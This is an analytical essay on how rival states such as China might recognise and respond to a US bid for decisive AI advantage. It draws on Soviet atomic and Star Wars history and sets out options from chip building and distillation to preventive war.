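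People who start from different theories of AI can disagree for a long time, even with the same evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will soon give someone a decisive advantage, and a Chinese official puts it at 5 percent. Both then see a series of striking results, each five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

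| Results seen | American official | Chinese official |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| One | 83% | 21% |
| Two | 96% | 57% |
| Three | 99% | 87% |

The Chinese official needs about three results to reach the confidence that the American official has after one. If striking results arrive every few months, this scepticism delays the rival by less than a year. A more stubborn sceptic might think that success in mathematics or coding is almost no evidence of whether AI can plan a war or run an economy. The same results would hardly change that sceptic's mind, and a government that listened only to such advisers could stay unworried for years. But China's government hears from several schools of thought, including company founders who now talk openly about AI that improves itself.

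The rival's slow institutions are probably the most dependable source of delay in its response. Officials who are convinced the trends matter still have to persuade their superiors, find money and win arguments with ministries that want to spend it on other things. Democracies and dictatorships both do this slowly when something else seems more urgent.

### How large a lead would be enough?

A rival's late start would matter less if the leading state needed to be very far ahead to dominate it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Perhaps no single step is decisive, and a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who want to race seem to assume instead that some level N would give a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N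 − 1.

If each doubling of METR's time horizon counts as one level, and a doubling takes 3.6 months, then a seven-month lead is about two levels and a fifteen-level lead is roughly four and a half years. Nobody knows whether a decisive lead would be three levels, fifteen or some other number, and time horizons are only one measure of capability. But the example shows how far today's lead could be from a decisive one.

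Several things would make it hard to stretch the lead that far:

- If returns to computing power and data diminish, catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. The rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's.
- The rival can steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states, observers generally place AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would take far more than a few months of quick fixes.
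- A rival that feels itself falling behind may turn to sabotage or even an attack.

The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion could greatly speed up research. At ten times the speed, the 54 months in the example would shrink to less than six. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make it more likely that people lose control of AI, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. This is a good reason for the leading state to avoid an explosion. But an uncontrolled American superintelligence could be just as dangerous to China as a controlled one, so a Chinese official who found the reply convincing would have more reason to pay attention to the trends.

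### How long could an effort go unrecognised?

Even if the rival's leaders have only a small chance each month of recognising a bid for decisive advantage, they are likely to recognise it within two years. If the monthly chance is 5 percent, the chance that they miss it for 24 months in a row is 0.95^24, or about 29 percent. If the monthly chance is 10 percent, the chance that they miss it falls to 0.90^24, or about 8 percent.

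A constant rate is also too generous to the leading state, because evidence accumulates. At first there may be only some unusual hiring and a few private test results. Later there will be new data centres, better released models, former employees who talk, and perhaps weapons that use the technology. Suppose the monthly chance of recognition is 2 percent for the first year, 5 percent for the next six months and 15 percent for the last six. The chance of getting through all 24 months is then

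0.98^12 × 0.95^6 × 0.85^6 ≈ 0.22

or 22 percent. Someone who judged by the quiet first year would have assumed 2 percent throughout and expected a 62 percent chance of success.

But recognition helps the rival only if there is still time to respond. If a response takes three months, the rival has to recognise the effort by month 21. If it takes a year, it has to do so by month 12. The next table shows the chance that recognition comes too late or not at all:

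| Monthly chance of recognition | Immediate response | Three-month response | Twelve-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, constant | 29% | 34% | 54% |
| 10%, constant | 8% | 11% | 28% |
| Rising from 2% to 15% | 22% | 35% | 78% |

The last row shows why the speed of the response matters. When most of the evidence appears near the end, the rival will probably notice it, but probably too late if it needs a year to respond. A state with spies already inside a laboratory might steal a model within months, while one that has to build chip factories needs years. The leading state therefore has to judge what its rival could do quickly as well as what its rival believes.

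These calculations treat each month as an independent chance for the rival to notice, which may overstate or understate the likelihood that it eventually does. A rival whose theory of AI rules out superintelligence could keep missing the signs, but a single defector with the right documents could reveal everything at once.

### The Soviet Union and the atomic bomb

The Soviet response to the American bomb project shows how long the gap between noticing and acting can be. It began with the kind of symmetry Katzke and Futerman describe. David Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that physicists in Britain and the Soviet Union drew on the same published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee in Birmingham, about how much material a nuclear chain reaction needs. Peierls and Otto Frisch used its method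 to show that a bomb would require only kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used it to reach a figure of ten kilograms, but Germany invaded before they could publish their result.

Senior people in Moscow had not expected an atomic weapon any time soon, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Leading Moscow scientists were sceptical when Maslov proposed military work on atomic energy in his 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*.

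Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, wanted nuclear research to restart but could persuade neither his colleagues nor the officials he approached. The missing American papers then convinced him that there was a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942. TIME reported the silence openly, telling its readers that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret and that *The Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

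The New York Review of Books, in a review of Holloway's book, says it is unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself, because spies had already supplied much better evidence. A British government report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Stalin ordered a project only after separate intelligence arrived about German work on a bomb.

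| Date | Event | Months since the British report arrived |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | British report reaches Moscow | 0 |
| April 1942 | Flyorov writes to Stalin | 6 |
| September 1942 | Stalin orders a small research project | 11 |
| September 1944 | Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, asks Beria for more support | 35 |
| August 1945 | Stalin begins a crash programme | 46 |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test | 94 |

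The Wilson Center, which holds Kurchatov's 1944 letter, describes him as pleading in it. As late as May 1945, he and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people. Nearly four years of secret reports had produced only a laboratory when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks after that public demonstration, on August 20, Stalin set up the special committee that turned the project into an urgent industrial effort, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction.

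A leading state could take only limited encouragement from this. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and superb intelligence, and the Americans still got the bomb four years earlier. But Stalin was fighting for survival against Germany, with the United States as an ally, and a three-year research project was easy to put off. China today has no such distraction and already regards the United States as its main competitor. The American monopoly also fell well short of a decisive advantage, since the Soviet Union used those four years to build its own bomb.

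### What the Americans got wrong

American officials then misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, according to War on the Rocks. The CIA's analysts were much closer but still off by years. In 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that they repeated that date on August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

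Their main mistake was to count on a Soviet shortage of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Western export controls were supposed to keep the Soviets from getting the equipment as well. But the estimates of Soviet reserves came from pre-war geological surveys. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals for which the CIA had no direct evidence, and in 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany.

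The CIA's analysts had evidence that their figures for Soviet uranium ore were wrong. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use on such a scale except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make as much as 60 tons of it. The analysts calculated that the Soviets did not have enough ore for a programme of that size. They concluded that the programme was going badly, rather than doubting their ore figures.

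One of their reports seemed to confirm this. According to Atomic Archive's text of the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they learned that the top of the Soviet government had been alarmed in mid-1947 at how slowly the work was going. The project was late, but only by its own ambitious schedule, which had called for a bomb in 1947. The analysts also used the American timetable as their guide, although the Soviets had the benefit of stolen designs, captured German specialists and the certainty that a bomb would work.

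The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later denied that the test had come as a surprise and said the estimate was off by only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive. That is true only if the error is measured from mid-1950, which the analysts had called the earliest possible date. The date they had called most probable was off by almost four years.

Americans who judge China by its supply of chips could make the same mistake. Chips are easier to count than uranium in the ground, and the shortage is real, but a rival can compensate with stolen designs, better algorithms or computing power rented abroad. A surprisingly good Chinese model would be today's equivalent of the calcium, and an analyst who already believed China lacked the chips to build it might look for reasons to dismiss it.

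### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game that began in China. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, reports that the Chinese military held high-level seminars on the match. Chinese strategists took it as proof that AI could handle the kind of complex analysis and planning that commanders do in war. In May 2017, AlphaGo also beat China's Ke Jie, and censors barred Chinese websites from streaming the match live.

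The best evidence on how Chinese military thinkers reacted comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The first, in 1988, called for "some sense of urgency" because of American progress, but few followed until 2015, when interest began to grow quickly. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 is an analysis of AlphaGo and its military uses. Hu Xiaofeng co-wrote that analysis and, nine years later, the *PLA Daily* article on AGI.

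In another 2016 article, Hu explained why AI seemed different from earlier military technology. A backward army could buy modern equipment and build up its computer networks over time, but with AI, "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up", because the war might be over first. This is very close to the idea of a decisive advantage, and a Chinese officer published it years before ChatGPT existed.

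In July 2017, about sixteen months after Lee's defeat, China's State Council issued the national AI plan with the 2030 target. The plan also made integrating AI with the economy, society and national defence a primary objective. Some analysts have called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending more on science.

AlphaGo was one of several causes. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy, which many Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 the White House published two documents on AI policy, and the Chinese plan resembles the American strategy in both its goals and its details. Some Chinese AI programmes began before any of these. The 140 articles are not enough to determine how much each contributed, especially because people who write about military AI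 tend to believe in it. A few did not, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding and "maximized imagination" could damage the army.

Still, the case makes it hard to count on China to discount the trends. Chinese strategists responded to Go matches played by a program that could do nothing else. They may have read too much into them, because both players in Go see the whole board, while commanders in war never have complete information. A rival may therefore react before a real military advantage exists, or to an advantage that never materializes.

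By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 should have an effect on Beijing. If Beijing took as long to respond as it did after AlphaGo, it would release a new plan in about March 2028. By then, at the rate METR currently measures, the time horizon of the best models would have doubled more than four times, from 27 hours to nearly 600. The delay could be shorter, because China had no national AI plan in 2016 and now has both a plan and at least seven developers capable of carrying out a new one.

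## How could a rival catch up, hedge or push back without force?

A government that sees a competitor's lead in AI as dangerous has many options besides sabotage and war. It can build more AI of its own, copy the leader's models, or concentrate on parts of the economy where the leader is weak. It can use trade and diplomacy to make the lead harder to keep. It can also protect its weapons and networks well enough that the lead never becomes dominance. China did some of each in 2025 and 2026, but often for ordinary reasons of trade and growth, so none of these steps proves that Beijing fears superintelligence.

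### Catching up

State banks can supply money quickly, but it can't buy chips that are barred from sale to China, so Beijing has used its spending to create a market for Chinese ones. In November 2025 it told new data-centre projects that had received any state funds to use only domestic AI chips, and in December it required chipmakers to use at least 50 percent Chinese equipment when they add capacity, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Guaranteed sales let Huawei invest in its Ascend chips and give programmers a reason to write software for them. Nvidia seems to agree that this works. In its annual report, it complained that exclusion from the Chinese data-centre market helped its competitors build larger communities of customers and developers, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς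 συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

In the meantime, however, Chinese laboratories have to work with worse chips. Huawei tries to compensate by using more of them. In July 2026 it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many chips to train large models together. China has plenty of electricity for this approach, but its shortage of high-bandwidth memory will probably keep domestic chips from closing the gap this decade.

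Chinese companies have filled part of the gap abroad. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The American rules of November 16, 2026, target both sources. If they worked perfectly, China would keep about 60 percent of the computing power it expected. By the 2020 scaling formula, a model trained with 60 percent as much computing power would have an error only 2.6 percent higher (0.6^−0.05 ≈ 1.026). The shortage would do more harm to Chinese companies' ability to run experiments and serve customers. Investors expected the rules to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. On November 17, shares in the developers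 MiniMax and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) fell by more than 6 percent, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent.

Pooling would be faster because the chips already exist. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.7 million H100 equivalents. At 40 percent efficiency, a tenth of them could do 10²⁶ operations, roughly a frontier training run, in about eleven days. But the chips are of many makes and are spread across many sites, and companies are using them to serve customers. Pooling them would also be the clearest sign Beijing could give that it was pursuing AGI, so it would have a reason not to pool them if it wanted to avoid alarming Washington.

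Loosening safety rules would cost the least money. China reviews chatbots before public release and could drop the review to save time. That would bring products out sooner but would do little to speed up research, which the review doesn't delay. Skipping tests for dangerous behaviour could save more time but would raise the risk of losing control of a Chinese model. Throughout 2026, Chinese leaders called for more attention to that risk, although their speeches don't show how carefully the laboratories test.

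### Distillation and espionage

Copying a better model is much quicker than building chip factories. Through distillation, a developer can get some of that model's abilities without paying for the experiments that produced them. It needs only the model's answers to a huge number of questions.

In June 2026 Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American lawmakers these people had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with its models between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, so a company that looked at the accounts one by one would see little that was odd.

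The campaigns also draw on a grey market in which dealers sell American AI to ordinary Chinese customers, whom the American companies do not serve. Dealers register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and sometimes travel to poor countries to recruit people who will pass identity checks in person. Some customers pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. The dealers can afford these discounts partly because they sell logs of the questions and answers to Chinese model makers. Even if Alibaba ended its campaign, a Chinese laboratory might still get training data from ordinary use, such as a professor in Wuhan editing a lecture with Claude.

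On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly warned about six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5. They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. In CyberScoop's account, leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it, while MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports only that the agencies thought the government probably knew.

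China's commerce ministry replied the next day. It called the accusation groundless but, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, mostly argued that distillation is a normal and neutral technique. It added that American companies have disclosed in their own research reports that they distilled Chinese models. It also accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private firms, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that developers everywhere use distillation, and the American agencies accept this, but they object to the scale and the concealment. The ministry responded to that complaint by objecting to the geographic restrictions in American user agreements, which the fake accounts were set up to evade.

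ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers save six or seven months by learning from American work as it appears. That is a rough upper limit on the time saved by distillation, because the estimate also includes what they learn from published papers and from seeing what is possible. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thinks distilled models make their developers look more capable than they are. He said in April that these models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

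Distillation has a serious weakness as a defence against dominance, because it works only on models that the leader lets people use. Washington briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026. Uren thinks the controls would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models. A company that depends on selling access can't withhold its models for long, but a government that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might force it to. The rival would then lose the ability to distill the leader's models when it most needed to catch up.

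A rival can use espionage to get models and methods it cannot buy, but espionage is unreliable. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI documents to a personal account before he resigned in December 2023. He also founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told a Chinese start-up programme about his knowledge of Google's technology, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges, which require intent to benefit a foreign government, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing.

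The case shows how hard it can be to tell a state operation from one engineer's ambition. It also shows how slowly punishment follows, and China has so far faced very few consequences for copying. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other companies only in October 2026, almost three years after Ding left Google. In June, Washington shelved a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

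### Robots, factories and open models

A rival can also accept second place in AI models for now and try to get more benefit from using them. China's "AI+" plan takes this approach, and its budget is easy to defend because the plan should raise productivity whether or not superintelligence is ever built.

China is furthest ahead in robotics. Its companies shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). But most of the buyers are researchers and other robot makers, and China's economic planners have warned of a bubble. American companies lead in some of the AI that controls robots. Chinese developers hope to overtake them with cheaper manufacturing and with data from robots at work, as The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots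 and related technology* (2026) reports. This data is valuable because robots can learn little from internet text about how hard to grip an egg or how a wet floor affects their balance.

Whether China's head start in humanoid robots protects it depends on how fast AI progresses. If new ideas take years to become weapons, as James Fearon expects, the country with the most factories and robots could build its own versions before the leader's became decisive. It could even have an advantage over a leader that had better designs but nowhere to build them. In a fast intelligence explosion, that head start would probably matter much less.

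A rival can also weaken the leader's monopoly by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital in Jakarta, for example, could run a Chinese model on its own computers without worrying that Washington would cut off its access. Cheap models also limit what American companies can charge, and those companies need revenue and confident investors to pay for their next data centres. Kimi K3's abilities set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, much as DeepSeek's had in 2025.

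But open models do nothing about an advantage that the leader keeps secret, and the leader can learn from them as easily as anyone else. The policy also suits a country that is behind, so if a Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough that no American company had, Beijing would have good reason to stop it from publishing the weights.

### Minerals and the November chip rules

China's strongest economic leverage is its control of materials that chipmakers need. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of the value, according to Mint's *China’s rare-earth escalation threatens trade talks*. A $30,000 processor would need a licence if it contained $30 worth of them. Tom's Hardware's *China’s new rare-earth curbs target chipmaking industry in retaliation to US restrictions* reports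 that the rules singled out materials for advanced logic and memory chips. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called this "an economic equivalent of nuclear war", though he doubted that China would go through with it.

Three weeks later, Xi and Trump agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended its toughest measures. In an informal bargain that followed, Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals, a faster result than any of China's other responses had achieved.

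The bargain did not hold. The US rules of November 16, 2026, require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies, and they restrict Chinese firms' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The next day China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists". But a week later Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to end on November 27 and now runs to January 10. China makes 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, so it could have retaliated just by letting the suspension end.

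The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives several reasons for the restraint. Chinese officials want to see how strictly Washington enforces the rules. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027 and thinks he can deal with Trump directly. Trump had also just backed the return of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who favours selling chips to China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing could reverse the suspension if the next American move went further.

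On November 30 China announced export controls on advanced legged and wheeled robots, to start on December 29. They look like retaliation, but probably not for the chip rules alone, because the United States had restricted foreign robots in July. The controls may hurt China more than anyone else. Shares in Unitree, which earns over 40 percent of its revenue abroad, fell as much as 9.2 percent after the announcement.

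China also has a more basic reason to use minerals sparingly. Each cutoff gives buyers more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, and China loses the threat once they have other suppliers. *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, in The Business Times, reports that American agencies already accuse Beijing of trying to stop companies from diversifying. The record since Busan suggests that the threat makes American restrictions riskier for Washington without preventing them. It may have helped keep DeepSeek off the blacklist in June, but it did not stop the November rules.

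A full embargo would be far more dangerous. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought aggressive use of the 2025 rules could cause an American recession, because so much of the economy now depends on building data centres. Washington might well see an embargo as an attack on its AI programme and retaliate in kind.

### Rallying other states

On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and China offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that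 most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that in August the organisation was still settling its leadership.

Through WAICO, China can gain customers for its models, votes on technical standards and sympathy in disputes with Washington, but these take years to build up, and WAICO can't inspect an American laboratory or make one slow down. American policy sometimes helps China win support. Indonesia and Brazil are both founding members, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), and four months after they signed, Washington named both as places from which chips might leak to China.

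The United States is gathering partners too. On November 17, the day after the US published the chip rules, Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in Manila and promoted deals to make them less dependent on a single supplier of minerals. This was probably a reference to China, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

### Hedging, and the lesson of Star Wars

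Hedging means ensuring that a leader's better AI cannot disarm or paralyse the rival. For nuclear forces, it includes the decoys, mobile launchers and isolated command systems that make a disarming strike hard. These measures also help against ordinary improvements in sensors and missiles, so the rival has reason to take them without knowing whether superintelligence is close.

China has also been removing foreign technology from its networks. In January 2026 it told companies to stop using cybersecurity software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. In August it began a national security investigation of imported printers and copiers that run foreign software, though Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) presents this as one of several responses to American trade measures. Removing foreign software closes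 some possible back doors, but it could leave Chinese companies more exposed if the domestic replacements are worse at stopping attackers who use AI.

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice between imitating and hedging in the 1980s. In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), a programme to research a shield against nuclear missiles, using lasers and other weapons in space. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Party's Central Committee. His account is much messier than a common version of the story, in which Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov saw that the shield would not work and persuaded Moscow to rely on cheap countermeasures.

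Velikhov chaired an official commission, which concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) recounts that Soviet scientists also pointed out early on that missiles could defeat the shield by spinning, burning their fuel faster or releasing decoys. Yet in July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes to develop its own missile defences and space weapons. The weapons ministries had seen a chance to fund their projects, and the sceptical scientists had helped them a little by recommending more research on beam weapons. Much of the new effort was old work under a new name, and one of the programmes even included the Mir space station.

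Five months later, Velikhov and fellow physicist Roald Sagdeev appeared at a press conference in Moscow. Two days earlier, Soviet military writers had published a list of possible countermeasures, including space mines and coatings to deflect lasers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. A foreign reader could easily have concluded that Moscow had decided against imitation, but it had secretly chosen to try both imitation and countermeasures.

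The Politburo asked for a coordinated set of countermeasures only in October 1986, after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had failed to agree on SDI at their summit in Reykjavik. The ministries presented their plans in July 1987, more than four years after Reagan's speech. One idea was to give a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so that it would split into eight targets while its engines were still burning. Most of the projects used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The government never carried out the measures for protecting its missiles, because it had meant to use them only if arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. But the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate missile cuts without first stopping SDI.

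Podvig thinks Moscow had effectively dropped the issue by the Washington summit of 1987. Westwick finds that Moscow's worries lasted until about 1989, partly because Soviet officers feared that lasers in orbit could strike targets on the ground. The two accounts agree that expert advice did not determine the Soviet response. Velikhov's commission was right about the technology, but the government still spent years on imitation because powerful ministries wanted it. China's chipmakers and laboratories would likewise gain from a race to match the United States, whatever scientists said about the trends.

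The comparison with AI is limited in several ways. Soviet engineers could study each part of the proposed shield and design something to defeat it, but nobody can list everything that a superintelligence might do. SDI's most ambitious weapons did not exist, whereas AI already writes software and proves theorems. The Soviet Union also had time to respond slowly. It took 52 months after Reagan's speech to produce a plan, and over 52 months at the rate METR currently measures, AI's time horizon would double about 14 times. Finally, China has far fewer warheads than the Soviets, who had thousands and could have lost most of them without losing their deterrent.

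China could apply the same idea to AI by protecting its ability to retaliate instead of matching everything the leader builds. This might prevent the outcome a Chinese government should fear most, in which the United States could make demands that China had no way to refuse. It would not protect Chinese companies from American competition, or anyone from an AI that nobody controls. Such hedges can also last a long time. Soviet engineers proposed a gliding warhead to get past SDI and tested it in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 to counter a new American missile defence.

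### Rivals without a leading AI developer

Russia has a large nuclear arsenal but no AI company near the frontier, so hedging is by far its best option. It can also run open Chinese models, and it joined WAICO as a founding member. Both make it more dependent on China, which could stop releasing its best models at any time. With so few ways to keep up, Russia may also find sabotage more tempting than China does.

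Most middle powers have neither nuclear weapons nor a frontier laboratory, but AI companies want their land, electricity and customers. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of investment related to data centres since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The investment gives Malaysia bargaining power but also a lot to lose. When the November rules came out, shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom fell by nearly 20 percent, and Singapore opened talks with Washington about how the rules would apply to it. A middle power can protect itself by buying from both the United States and China and by running essential services on open models on its own computers, so that neither government can switch them off.

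For a state with China's resources, the main options compare roughly as follows:

| Response | Time before it helps | Main cost | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips and data centres | Years | Very high spending, with worse chips in the meantime | Low |
| Pooling existing chips | Months | Less computing power for customers | Moderate, because it looks like a bid for AGI |
| Looser safety rules | Months | More accidents, perhaps very serious ones | Low at first |
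| Distillation | Months after each release | Low | Moderate, mainly through sanctions |
| Stealing models or designs | Immediate if it works, but unpredictable | Low spending, some diplomatic damage | Moderate to high |
| Broad deployment and robotics | Years | High, but much of it should pay for itself | Low |
| Open-weight models | Months | Lost revenue, and the leader can use them too | Low |
| Mineral controls | Weeks | Lost exports, and buyers look for other suppliers | High if China enforces them fully |
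| Coalition building | Years | Low | Low |
| Protecting the deterrent and networks | Months for decoys, years for new missiles | Moderate | Low to moderate |

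## When would a rival sabotage or attack?

Building chips, copying models and hiding missiles all leave the leading state free to keep developing its AI. A rival that expected these measures to fail, or to work too late, might consider preventive action, meaning sabotage or force used now to stop a competitor from becoming stronger later. Against a nuclear power, this is a terrible option that most governments would rule out at once. But a state can have reasons to choose it even when it wants peace, has good information and knows that its competitor wants peace too.

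### The commitment problem

James Fearon argued in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, that because war destroys lives and property, there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are quarrelling over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each on average, so both would be better off with any division that gives each more than 40. States may still miss such a deal and go to war because they bluff about their strength, or because one of them is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to honour the deal later, since no court can enforce it.

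Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose two states have 100 to divide, 10 this year and 90 afterwards, and that fighting a war would leave the rival 10 worse off. Suppose also that the leading state's AI will cut the rival's chance of winning from 50 percent to 10 percent by next year. Fighting for the remaining 90 would then be worth 0.1 × 90 − 10 = −1 to the rival, so it would not fight, and the leading state could take everything. Before then, the leading state can hand over at most this year's 10. The rival can therefore expect at most 10 from peace, compared with 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from war now, so it attacks even though neither state has miscalculated. A permanent even split would have given each state 50, and the leading state might sincerely offer one, but next year it would have no reason to honor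 the offer.

Smaller shifts are manageable. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, waiting could be worth

10 + (0.45 × 90 − 10) = 40.5

which just beats war.

A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of a large shift in power. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining such an advantage that would still bind it afterwards, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work on it. He also notes that even if the United States could defeat China, it might choose not to, because it could lose trade or have a few surviving warheads land on its cities. Beijing would then depend on American self-interest rather than an American promise, which is somewhat better but still uncomfortable.

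Nuclear weapons matter as much as AI in this example because they make war more destructive. If the rival stood to lose 60 from war instead of 10, fighting now would be worth 50 − 60 = −10, and the rival would do better to give in, however steep its decline. So the commitment problem leads to open war between nuclear powers only if the rival expects to keep the fighting limited, or thinks submission would be about as bad as ruin.

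### When does preventive action pay?

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Preventive action pays if

chance that the bid succeeds × chance that action stops it × loss avoided > cost of acting

Suppose action has a 50 percent chance of stopping the bid, and the rival would lose 90 if dominated and 10 by acting. Acting is then worthwhile if the chance of a successful bid is above 10 / (0.5 × 90), or about 22 percent. Officials who are 80 percent confident in each of the first three of the four beliefs behind a drastic response put that chance at 51 percent, well above the threshold. If doubts about American progress lower their confidence in the second belief to 20 percent, the chance falls to 13 percent and acting is no longer worthwhile.

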